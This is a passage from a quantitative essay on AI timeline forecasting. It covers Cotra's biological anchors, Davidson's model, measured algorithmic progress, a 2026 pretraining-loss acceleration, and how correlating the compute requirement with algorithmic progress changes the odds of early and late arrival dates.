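| Cotra's inputs from 2025, as Hadshar lists them | 2.1 to 2.6 | 0.33 to 0.42 | 9.5 to 12.2 |
| Davidson's original model, according to Crox | 2.5 | 0.40 | 10.1 |
| Cotra and Davidson, according to Alexander | 3.6 | 0.56 | 7.2 |
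| Epoch AI's measurements, according to Alexander | 10.7 | 1.03 | 3.9 |
| Epoch AI's measurements, according to Crox | 12 | 1.08 | 3.7 |

The number 3.6 is easy to misread because Alexander also gives it as Epoch AI's measured growth in physical compute alone. Multiplying this growth rate by a threefold annual gain from algorithms gives roughly 10.7.

Growth of 2.5 times a year fits Cotra's forecast better than growth of 3.6 times. The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10^23 FLOP, and her anchors' average was about 10^34.5, a gap of 11.5 orders of magnitude. Compute growing 2.5 times a year reaches her average in 2049, close to her median of 2052, whereas compute growing 3.6 times a year reaches it in 2041. At 10.7 times a year, the date is 2031, so correcting the growth rate without changing her requirement is enough to bring her forecast close to current ones.

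Alexander attributes the error to Cotra's relying mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months. Later research found much slower progress on easy tasks like that one than on hard tasks. Cotra also assumed slower progress than the study had found, because researchers cannot directly optimize for a transformative task that no model can yet do. She said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

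She expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the actual gain was about threefold, according to Alexander's figures. Without her cautious adjustment, the image-recognition trend would have given an estimate of 1.7 times a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, the adjustment accounts for roughly 30% of the error, and the choice of evidence accounts for the rest.

The threefold figure is uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times more efficient over six years, or 1.9 times a year.

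That is closer to the old image-recognition trend than to Epoch AI's figure, but runs of this size probably don't capture many of the gains. Patel and Han point out that many improvements to models mattered because they made much larger training runs possible. They also expect careful data selection to help large models less than small ones, so runs of this size would overstate its benefit.

Crox's calculations also complicate the claim that algorithmic progress was decisive. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. Crox reports that the measured growth rates alone moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Lowering the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP alone moved it further, to 2032. The two changes together gave late 2028. Crox's average across scenarios, some of which have slower growth later, was 2030.

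Crox based the lower requirement on a judgment that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which he acknowledged was hard to support with data. If that judgment is right, the error in the requirement mattered at least as much in Davidson's model as the error in growth.

Astral Codex Ten quotes Hobbhahn's complaint about single values and suggests that distributions for growth might have given Cotra's model more uncertainty about very early dates. The formula above suggests that the effect would have been small. With a gap of 11.5 OOM, a spread of 5.6 OOM and growth of 0.4 OOM a year, the probability of arrival by 2030 is 9%, close to the 8% in Cotra's model. Giving growth a standard deviation of 0.2 OOM a year, half the growth rate, raises that probability only to 10%. The same change raises the probability of arrival after 2100 from about 0.01% to 11%.

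Adding uncertainty around the wrong rate mostly makes late dates more likely. Centering it on the measured rate of 1.03 OOM a year would have raised the probability of arrival by 2030 to more than 40%. A formal sensitivity analysis could still have shown Cotra that algorithmic progress deserved more of her research time, which is the more persuasive part of Alexander's argument.

### Faster progress in 2026

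All of these calculations treat growth as constant until it reaches a limit. Evidence from 2026 suggests that it can also change abruptly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, records how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first and usually largest phase of training. The measure is log-perplexity, a form of pretraining loss. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each correct next token, so lower is better (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026).

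Cotra now works at the AI evaluation organization METR. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since put the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

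Steady growth in effective compute would not produce this pattern. Under a scaling law like the one in the Direct Approach, each further OOM reduces the loss by less than the one before, so with steady growth the loss should fall more slowly over time. For the loss to fall seven times as fast from the same level, effective compute would have to grow by about seven times as many OOM a year.

That is hard to believe as a lasting change, but it makes more sense if earlier growth was unusually slow. In a comment on *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. Mowshowitz (2026) likewise notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the measure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Averaged over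 the period since GPT-3.5, the loss fell by somewhat less than 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. Suppose the median estimate of the remaining gap is 6 OOM, with a standard deviation of 3 OOM, and growth has been 1 OOM a year. A one-time gain of 2 OOM shortens the median wait from six years to four and leaves the standard deviation at three years. If growth instead doubles permanently, the median wait falls to three years and the standard deviation to a year and a half. Less than a year of data after the break is too little to tell which explanation is closer to the truth.

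It is also unclear how much of the change is due to algorithms. Raschka would like to see the same results plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss also does not include the later phase of reinforcement learning. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Two broad indices of AI capability show no matching change in trend.

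Those broader measures have not followed a single straight line either. Epoch AI found that three of four capability metrics had sped up earlier, around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Pretraining loss at OpenAI was nearly flat in those years. The change of pace therefore comes at different times in the two kinds of measure, and a forecaster who fits one constant growth rate will get different answers depending on the measure and years they choose.

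## What correlation between the requirement and algorithmic progress does to the dates

The calculations so far have mostly treated the compute requirement and the growth of effective compute as independent. In such a simulation, a trial with a requirement of 10^40 FLOP is as likely to have fast algorithmic progress as one with a requirement of 10^28 FLOP. In the simple model, this assumption does not affect the median arrival date, but it strongly affects the probability of very early and very late dates.

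### How a simulation draws correlated values

Correlation measures how strongly two inputs tend to be high or low together, and independent inputs have a correlation of zero. Here, a positive correlation means that high requirements tend to come with fast algorithmic progress, and a negative one means they tend to come with slow progress.

The ordinary correlation coefficient uses the values themselves, which is a problem when one input covers many OOM. Suppose the logarithm of the requirement and the growth rate are both normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, and the logarithm has a spread of 3 OOM. If a forecaster measured the requirement in FLOP instead of OOM, the correlation would be about 10^-10, because a few very large requirements would account for nearly all the variance.

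Rank correlation avoids this problem. It replaces each value with its position in a sorted list and measures the correlation between the positions. Taking logarithms does not change the order, so the rank correlation in this example is 0.48 in either unit.

A forecaster who wants to add correlation usually also wants to keep the distribution already chosen for each input. Ronald Iman and W. J. Conover published a method for this in 1982. SAS's *Simulate correlated variables by using the Iman-Conover transformation* (2021) explains that it produces approximately the desired correlation without changing the distribution of any single variable. It does so by reordering values that the simulation has already drawn:

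1. Draw 100,000 requirements and, separately, 100,000 growth rates.
2. Draw 100,000 pairs of numbers from a reference distribution that has the desired correlation. These pairs only supply a pattern.
3. Reorder the requirements to match the ranks of the first numbers in the pairs, so that the largest requirement goes where the largest first number is, and so on. Reorder the growth rates in the same way to match the second numbers.
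4. Calculate an arrival date from each requirement and the growth rate now next to it.

According to *The Iman-Conover Method*, a page in the Aggregate software's documentation, the method works well because it is easy to generate a reference sample with a known ordinary correlation, and ordinary correlation is typically close to rank correlation.

The table pairs five growth rates with five gaps between requirement and supply in two different orders, one with a rank correlation of +0.8 and the other with −0.8.

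| Gap (OOM) | Growth at +0.8 (OOM a year) | Wait (years) | Growth at −0.8 (OOM a year) | Wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 11.7 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 13 | 1.0 | 13.0 | 1.0 | 13.0 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 11.4 | 0.6 | 26.7 |

The longest wait is 13 years with the positive correlation and almost 27 years with the negative one.

Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, the code for Tom Davidson's forecast, lets users set rank correlations between groups of inputs. Users describe each input by its 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles and enter the correlations in a spreadsheet.

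A simulation can also link two inputs by ruling out impossible combinations, but this does change their distributions. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates the gap in effective compute between training AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks and training AI that can perform all of them. Davidson's best guess was 4 OOM. This gap cannot be larger than the distance from current training runs to the requirement, so a low requirement rules out a large gap. Enforcing that limit reduced the median gap in his simulation to about 3.3 OOM.

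### The arrival formula with correlation

Let D be the median gap in OOM and s the spread of the gap. Effective compute grows at an unknown but constant rate with mean g and standard deviation v, both in OOM per year. The correlation between the gap and the growth rate is r.

After t years, supply exceeds the requirement if t times the growth rate is larger than the gap. The difference between the two has a mean of tg − D. Its variance is s² + t²v² − 2trsv, where the last term has a minus sign because the calculation subtracts the gap from the growth. If the gap and the growth rate are jointly normal, the probability of arrival within t years is

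P(arrival within t years) = Φ((tg − D) / √(s² + t²v² − 2trsv)),

where Φ has the same meaning as in the earlier formula for independent inputs, which is the special case of r = 0.

The table uses the same example as before, with a gap of 10 OOM, a spread of 3 OOM, and growth of 1 OOM a year with a standard deviation of 0.25.

| Arrival | r = +0.5 | r = 0 | r = −0.5 | Growth known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
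| Within 5 years | 2.8% | 6.2% | 9.3% | 4.8% |
| Within 10 years | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After 15 years | 7.3% | 14.9% | 19.7% | 4.8% |
| After 20 years | 1.1% | 4.3% | 7.7% | 0.04% |
| 90% range (years) | 5.7 to 15.9 | 4.7 to 19.4 | 4.1 to 22.5 | 5.1 to 14.9 |

Very late arrival usually requires a large gap and slow growth, and very early arrival a small gap and fast growth. A positive correlation between gap and growth makes both combinations rarer. If the two are independent, the chance that the gap is at least one standard deviation above average while growth is at least one below is 2.5%. A correlation of +0.5 reduces that chance to 0.4%, and a correlation of −0.5 raises it to 6.2%.

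The median stays at 10 years because tg − D is zero in year 10, whatever the value under the square root. *Improvements on the Development of Correlated Input Variables for Monte Carlo Simulation* (Henke, 2024) describes a similar pattern in sums of uncertain costs, where the error from using the wrong correlation generally grows with distance from the median. In this model, a forecaster therefore needs the correlation to report the probability of arrival within five years, but not to report the median date.

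With a correlation of +0.5, arrival within 5 years is even less likely than if growth were known exactly. Uncertain growth adds t²v² to the variance, but the correlation removes 2trsv, which is larger until t reaches 2rs/v, or year 12 in this example. Until then, uncertainty about growth offsets some of the uncertainty about the requirement. After that, the accumulated error in growth makes the distribution wider than if growth were known exactly.

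In this formula, r is the correlation between the requirement and total growth in effective compute, which depends on spending and hardware as well as algorithmic progress. Suppose algorithmic progress has a standard deviation of 0.2 OOM a year, and spending and hardware together have a standard deviation of 0.15 OOM a year and are independent of both algorithmic progress and the requirement. Total growth then has a standard deviation of 0.25 OOM a year. A correlation of 0.5 between the requirement and algorithmic progress therefore becomes a correlation of 0.4 with total growth, and the probability of arrival after year 20 is 1.7%, compared with 1.1% if r were 0.5.

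The tails also depend on more than the correlation coefficient. To specify how two inputs vary together, a forecaster needs a copula, a function that joins two separate distributions into one joint distribution. For example, Clemen and Reilly (1999) join a beta distribution to a lognormal one with a copula whose single parameter sets the strength of the dependence. The arrival formula above assumes the copula of a joint normal distribution.

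Other copulas can give different answers with the same correlation. Suppose the gap and growth are perfectly correlated in half of all trials and independent in the other half. Their overall correlation is still 0.5, and their individual distributions don't change. But the probability of arrival after year 20 is about 2.2%, twice as high as in the table, because nearly all late arrivals come from the independent half.

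### The dependence in Cotra's model

Cotra's model includes a positive correlation of this kind, even though it uses single values for algorithmic progress. She chose those values separately for each biological anchor, and generally assigned faster progress and more room for further gains to the anchors with higher requirements.

| Anchor | Time to halve the requirement | Headroom (OOM) | Time to use up the headroom | Median in 2020 (FLOP) | Median by 2100 (FLOP) |
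|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 2 | 23 years | 10^28 | 10^26 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 2 | 20 years | 10^31 | 3 × 10^29 |
| Genome | 3 years | 3 | 30 years | 3 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^30 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 3 | 20 years | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^31 |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 4 | 27 years | 10^38 | 10^34 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 5 | 33 years | 10^41 | 10^36 |

The times to use up the headroom assume that the compute requirement halves at a steady rate until it reaches the limit. Her 2100 median for the short horizon is half an OOM higher than a headroom of 2 OOM implies, probably because of rounding.

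The lowest and highest medians are 13 OOM apart in 2020 but only 10 OOM apart by 2100. With her weights for the six anchors, the spread between the medians falls from 3.5 to 2.4 OOM. If every anchor instead had 3 OOM of headroom, which matches the average fall in her medians, the medians would range from 10^25 to 10^38 FLOP by 2100. That range is as wide as in 2020 because subtracting the same amount from every exponent doesn't change the differences between them.

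Across the six medians, the requirement has a correlation of 0.98 with headroom and 0.78 with the annual rate of progress. The correlations are weaker in the full distribution because the requirement varies within each anchor while the rate and headroom stay fixed. A requirement of 10^36 FLOP, for instance, has 3 OOM of headroom if it comes from the medium-horizon anchor and 5 OOM if it comes from the evolution anchor. With the spreads estimated earlier for each anchor, the correlations in the full distribution are about 0.6 for headroom and 0.5 for the rate of progress.

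These correlations have only a modest effect on her results. They reduce the total spread of the requirement from 5.6 OOM in 2020 to about 5.0 OOM by 2100, because most of the remaining spread is within the anchors. Suppose that physical training runs eventually level off at 10^35 FLOP. The table shows the probability that a run of that size would be large enough once algorithms can improve no further, again using the earlier estimates of each anchor's spread.

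| Anchor | With 3 OOM of headroom for every anchor | With Cotra's 2100 medians |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 97% | 96% |
| Short horizon | 94% | 89% |
| Long horizon | 50% | 59% |
| Evolution | 29% | 43% |

The genome and medium-horizon anchors have 3 orders of magnitude of headroom in both cases, so their probabilities do not change. With her weights, and with the 10% reserved for "none of these" counted as a failure, the total probability rises only from about 67% to 69%. A loss for the short horizon, which has a larger weight, partly offsets the gains for the two highest anchors.

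At her rates, differences in headroom matter little before about 2040, when the first anchors reach their limits. By then, faster progress for the evolution anchor has brought its median only 1.3 OOM closer to the lifetime anchor's. The gap narrows by the remaining 1.7 OOM later, when the lifetime anchor has run out of headroom and the evolution anchor still has some left.

At the rates in more recent estimates, algorithmic progress would reach its limits much sooner. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, heavily revised in February 2026, collects three estimates for language models in which the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. Halving every eight months from 2020 to 2026 gives a gain of 2.7 OOM, which already exceeds Cotra's limit of 2 OOM for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. At that rate, progress would reach the evolution anchor's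 limit of 5 OOM in about 2031.

Either the limits on algorithmic progress for the lower anchors were too tight, or gains measured on language models overstate progress toward a transformative model. A forecaster who replaces the halving times but keeps the limits implicitly accepts the second explanation. In that forecast, algorithmic progress stops reducing the compute requirement for the low anchors after the mid-2020s but continues to reduce it for the high anchors for several more years.

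### Rates, headroom and reference years

The requirement can be correlated with the rate of algorithmic progress or with the headroom for it, and these correlations affect the dates differently. Both are easy to confuse with an error in the reference year. A forecaster who starts counting progress before the year whose algorithms the requirement is based on counts some of the gain twice.

In a simple example that separates these effects, physical compute grows by 0.6 OOM a year and algorithms normally add 0.4 OOM a year. The gap is 7, 10 or 13 OOM in the low, middle and high cases.

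| Assumption | Wait with a 7 OOM gap | Wait with a 10 OOM gap | Wait with a 13 OOM gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate, unlimited headroom | 7.0 years | 10.0 years | 13.0 years |
| Algorithms add 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 OOM a year | 8.8 years | 10.0 years | 10.8 years |
| Same rate, 3 OOM of headroom in every case | 7.0 years | 11.7 years | 16.7 years |
| Same rate, headroom of 2, 3 or 4 OOM | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 15.0 years |
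| Two years of progress counted twice, unlimited headroom | 6.2 years | 9.2 years | 12.2 years |

If algorithmic progress is faster when the requirement is higher, the low and high cases move toward the middle from the first year onward. The difference between their waits shrinks from six years to two.

The headroom for algorithmic progress affects the date only if algorithms reach their limit before the gap closes. At 0.4 OOM a year, 3 OOM of headroom lasts seven and a half years, and a developer facing a 7 OOM gap closes it before then. With a 13 OOM gap, algorithms reach their limit long before the gap closes, and spending and hardware have to provide the remaining 10 OOM. One more OOM of headroom in this high case brings the date forward by 1.7 years, because spending and hardware would need that long to provide the same gain.

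Someone might believe that a very inefficient starting point leaves more room for algorithmic improvement without believing that researchers will find the improvements any faster. In a model with a short forecasting period, a correlation between the requirement and the room for improvement might have almost no effect on the results, while a correlation with the rate of improvement could matter right away.

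Counting two years of progress twice makes every date in this example 0.8 years too early. Unlike correlation in the basic formula, this error shifts the median. The forecaster can correct it without new evidence about AI because it is an accounting mistake.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which draws the requirement, the rate of progress and the headroom separately, contains a small error of this kind. It states the requirement for 2023 algorithms, but its specification counts algorithmic progress from 2022, so one year of gains is counted twice. At the model's median rate of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 OOM a year, this makes the requirement about half as large as it should be. Effective compute grows by about 1.1 OOM a year, so arrival dates come out three or four months too early, a small shift in a distribution that extends over many decades.

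Davidson's forecast has a larger discrepancy in its labels. Davidson gives a median requirement of 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, while the results page for the same model, *Monte Carlo analysis*, gives the same number for 2022 algorithms. Confusing the two years shifts the requirement by 0.24 OOM if algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, as Davidson assumed, and by 0.95 OOM, or a factor of nine, if it triples every year, the rate Astral Codex Ten cites for the years since 2020.

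If a requirement assumes 2022 algorithms but a forecaster counts progress from 2020, the forecaster counts two years of gains twice and the dates come out too early. Counting from 2022 when the requirement assumes 2020 algorithms leaves out two years of gains, so the dates come out too late.

Even a correct change of reference year can create a correlation between inputs that were originally independent. To restate a 2020 requirement for 2026 algorithms, a forecaster subtracts six years of progress. If the rate of progress is uncertain, the restated requirement is lower in trials with faster progress, so the requirement and the rate are negatively correlated.

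In the worked example with independent inputs, suppose that year 0 is 2020, that all the uncertainty about growth comes from algorithms, and that nobody has measured algorithmic progress since. By 2026, the median gap has fallen from 10 to 4 OOM, and its spread has risen from 3 to 3.4 OOM. The correlation between the gap and growth is now −0.45.

A forecaster who drew the new gap and the growth rate independently would find a 2.0% probability of arrival after 2040. The correct figure is 4.3%, the same as before the change of reference year. To preserve the correlation, the simulation can draw the 2020 requirement and the growth rate first, then subtract the six years of progress separately in each trial.

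## Whether a larger requirement goes with faster or slower algorithmic progress

A forecaster who treats the compute requirement and algorithmic progress as correlated has to choose the sign of the correlation, which mainly affects the odds of very early and very late dates. There are reasonable arguments for both signs. Some concern how much algorithms can still improve, and others concern how fast they improve each year.

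### Inefficiency as headroom

The usual argument for a positive correlation is that the more compute training takes today, the more room researchers have to reduce it. People learn to do expert work with fairly little computation. If an AI system needs far more, that is because present algorithms learn less efficiently than the brain does, and better algorithms could eventually close that gap.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate this for AI that can fully automate AI research. They assume that a developer trains such a system with 10^28 FLOP and that the trained system gets as much research done per FLOP as a human expert. Human learning takes about 10^24 FLOP, the starting point of Cotra's lifetime anchor, so it is 4 orders of magnitude more efficient than the AI's training. They call this a "very toy calculation" and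 widen the result to 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

The same subtraction works for other requirements. The table also varies the brain's computing rate over Carlsmith's range.

| Requirement (FLOP) | Headroom if the brain performs 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 4 OOM | 2 OOM | 0 OOM |
| 10^28 | 6 OOM | 4 OOM | 2 OOM |
| 10^32 | 10 OOM | 8 OOM | 6 OOM |

If algorithms ever matched human learning, the requirement would end up at 10^24 FLOP wherever it had started, so each extra OOM in the starting requirement adds a full OOM of headroom. This link is much stronger than in Cotra's limits, where headroom grows by only 3 OOM as the requirement grows by 13 OOM.

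Davidson and Houlden expect a further 4 to 10 OOM of gains beyond human learning. The largest item is training data. The brain has about 10^14 synapses but only about 10^9 seconds of experience, whereas the Chinchilla rule is about 20 data points per parameter. If that rule applied to brains, a smaller network with more experience could match one with 4 to 5 OOM less compute, though they allow for a saving of as little as 1 OOM. They also list more relevant and better-organized lessons, learning rules that biology cannot implement, and copies that share what they learn directly. The high estimates add up to 14 OOM, which they cut to 10 because some items probably overlap.

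These further gains are less relevant to a compute requirement. Davidson and Houlden interpret them as greater ability from a fixed training budget, and think the possible reduction in the budget needed for a fixed ability could be much smaller. For example, nobody will train a human-level system with the compute GPT-4 uses to produce one word. The gains are also unrelated to how high the requirement is, so uncertainty about them weakens the correlation.

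The main objection to the argument is that a requirement can also be high because the task is hard. Split the logarithm of the requirement into the compute that the best possible algorithm would need and the extra that present algorithms waste. Only the waste is headroom. If the two parts are independent, with spreads of m for the hardness of the task and w for the waste, the correlation between requirement and headroom is

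w / √(m² + w²).

If hardness and waste have equal spreads, the correlation between requirement and headroom is 0.71. It falls to 0.45 if hardness has twice the spread of waste, and to zero if all the uncertainty is about hardness. Each extra OOM of requirement adds, on average, w²/(m² + w²) OOM of headroom, where m is the spread for hardness and w is the spread for waste. Cotra's limits fit a spread for hardness a little under twice that for waste.

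The human example limits this objection, because a task that people learn with 10^24 FLOP cannot intrinsically require more than that. But a newborn's brain already has a structure that evolution found, and the 10^24 FLOP do not include the compute used to find it. Anyone who takes the evolution anchor seriously thinks that this search could account for most of the total compute. Davidson and Houlden note that the human genome holds no more than about 10^9 bits, so the inherited part of the brain's learning algorithm must be short. However, finding even a short algorithm can take a great deal of compute.

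The argument also concerns only how far algorithms can improve, so linking it to speed requires another assumption. In their simulation, Davidson and Houlden assume that the returns to research fall by equal steps with each doubling of software quality and reach zero at the limit, so more headroom keeps returns high for longer. They acknowledge that this decline could be too steep or too gentle. They also point out that gains this large would be unprecedented. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by 2 OOM over three years, and did not find a much larger gain over any period.

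### Larger gains at larger scale

A positive correlation could also arise because some improvements save more compute in larger training runs. If a new method cuts compute by a factor of 10 in a small run and a factor of 1,000 in a huge one, it will reduce a high requirement by more orders of magnitude than a low one.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues provide the most direct evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They began with ablations, experiments that remove one improvement at a time and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same loss. Most single changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient, while multiplying the separate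 gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

They then compared two architectures using tiny models of several sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTM was the standard language model before 2017, and the Transformer has been the basis of nearly all large ones since. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's loss fell more steeply as compute increased, so its advantage grew with scale. A Transformer without the improvements made after 2017 had almost the same slope as a modern one, which suggests that those improvements reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at every scale.

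Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 |
| Better division of compute between parameters and data | 3.7 |
| Everything that does not depend on scale | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The gains in the first two rows depend on scale and make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might have been only a factor of 20.

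These results give a rough idea of how strong the link could be. The advantage of Transformers over LSTMs on the compute frontier grew by about 63% a year while training budgets grew 4.1-fold a year, so it slightly more than doubled with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. If that relation held at every scale, and one target needed 4 orders of magnitude more compute than another with LSTMs, switching to Transformers would reduce the larger requirement by about 1 order of magnitude more than the smaller one.

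However, the switch to Transformers happened before the reference year of any forecast in use today. A requirement for 2020 algorithms already assumes Transformers, so the switch cannot lower it further. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the baseline matters with mixture of experts, a newer method in which a model uses only part of its network for each word. A series of ever larger models of this kind shows exponential progress when compared with an LSTM, but only a constant factor of two when compared with an ordinary Transformer. The correlation would be positive from now on only if researchers found new methods whose advantage grows with scale.

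The extrapolation is also long. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, and that the dependence on scale might change at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference in slopes by 25%, and the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain. They could not rule out that better settings would have improved the LSTM's slope, because few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs.

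Better data could instead explain much of the measured progress. Epoch AI points out that models improved considerably in the year before its analysis without much growth in training compute. That is easier to explain by better data than by methods that help only at scale. Nobody knows whether gains from data grow with scale. Patel and Han expected careful data selection to help large models less than small ones, which would make the correlation more negative.

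Benchmark records do not settle the question either. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b,

where b rises as algorithms improve and k stays the same. With a constant k, the line moves without changing slope, so the annual saving is the same factor at 10^21 FLOP as at 10^25. They write that the saving could well be larger at 10^25 but that they do not have enough data to test this.

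### A missing capability as a common cause

The correlation may be negative, because one obstacle could both raise the requirement and slow down research. For example, present algorithms might lack some ability, such as learning a months-long task from a handful of attempts. Developers might compensate by using an enormous amount of compute. If researchers do not understand what is missing, or cannot measure it, they will also be slow to fix it.

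This argument can hold even if there is a lot of headroom. Suppose the requirement is 10^32 FLOP if the ability is missing and 10^28 if it is not, and that algorithms could eventually reduce it to 10^24 in both cases. Let progress be 0.25 OOM a year in the first case and 0.5 in the second. After eight years, the requirements are 10^30 and 10^24 FLOP, so the difference has grown from 4 to 6 OOM. It then shrinks, reaching zero 32 years from the start. In this example, a larger requirement goes with more headroom but slower progress.

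One weakness of the argument is that AI does not always gain missing abilities gradually. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's report distinguishes steady improvement from breakthroughs that make an impossibly expensive training run feasible. Progress was also uneven in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, where the change of architecture alone accounted for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

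A constant slow rate represents this poorly. A forecaster could instead give the high-requirement case a 5% chance each year of a 4 OOM breakthrough. Until the breakthrough happens, expected progress is 0.2 OOM a year, but about half of the trials would go 13 years without one, and a few would get it almost immediately. The common-cause argument would then make very late dates more likely without ruling out early ones.

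Cotra had a related reason to expect slow progress. Her evidence came from tasks with clear benchmarks that many researchers were trying to improve. Besides the image-recognition study, she cited linear programming, an older kind of optimization problem. The time needed to solve such problems on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months over 21 years. An informal reading of six other fields gave halving times of 13 to 36 months.

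No such benchmark existed for a transformative model, so she expected progress to come only indirectly. She also thought that halving the compute might require separate advances in vision, language and motor control. If each took a third of the training compute, a method that eliminated the compute needed for language would reduce the total by only a third.

Cotra's argument compares transformative tasks with narrow ones. If we also assume that a broader ability requires both more compute and more separate advances, then higher compute requirements should come with slower algorithmic progress. Cotra instead assumed faster progress for the anchors with higher requirements.

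### Faster measured progress on harder tasks

The record since 2020 seems to contradict her expectation. Measured progress has been faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, by as much as a factor of ten according to Astral Codex Ten. If "hard" means "needs a lot of compute with old algorithms", this is what a positive correlation would look like.

Some of the pattern comes from the way researchers measure progress. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that old models can reach an easy target with a moderate amount of extra compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. For a hard target, old models might need an almost unlimited amount, and better algorithms then explain nearly all the improvement. If an old method never exceeds 70% accuracy however long it trains, the measured gain from its successor is finite for a 69% target and infinite for a 71% target, although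 the algorithms are the same in both comparisons.

The sample also excludes tasks that no approach has solved, which are the ones the common-cause argument is about. Researchers can measure how fast the compute for a task has fallen only after some model has done the task, so the hard tasks in the sample are those on which progress was fast enough for a model to succeed.

Even among tasks that models can do, progress does not always get faster as the capability level rises. The discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives rates for models that score 30, 35 and 40 on a general capability index. The compute needed to reach those scores fell by 1.22, 1.41 and 1.22 orders of magnitude a year, respectively. The three scores are close together, so these rates are only weak evidence against a trend over a wider range.

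Cotra's reason is also more plausible than the record suggests, because the record shows language models improving quickly on tasks that developers could measure and were working on directly. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune models to benchmarks in ways that do not carry over to real work, though it expects the true rate to be only slightly lower as a result. Nobody knows how quickly the requirement falls for an ability that cannot yet be measured.

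### Progress that depends on experimental compute

All of these arguments are about the task or the algorithms. A correlation can also come from the supply of compute, because researchers need compute to test their ideas.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build a forecast on this dependence. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Their model has two equations:

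Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C the compute for training, A the algorithmic gain and E the compute for experiments. The parameter β is positive, so ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve. The parameter λ determines how much additional experiments speed up progress.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. For that rate to stay constant, A^β has to grow as fast as E^λ, which gives

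growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E.

If experimental compute grows half as fast, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows half as fast too. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that most of this adjustment takes only months at recent rates of compute growth. They then assume that training and experiments each keep a fixed share of total research compute. Under that assumption, because the time horizon and research compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute.

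They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

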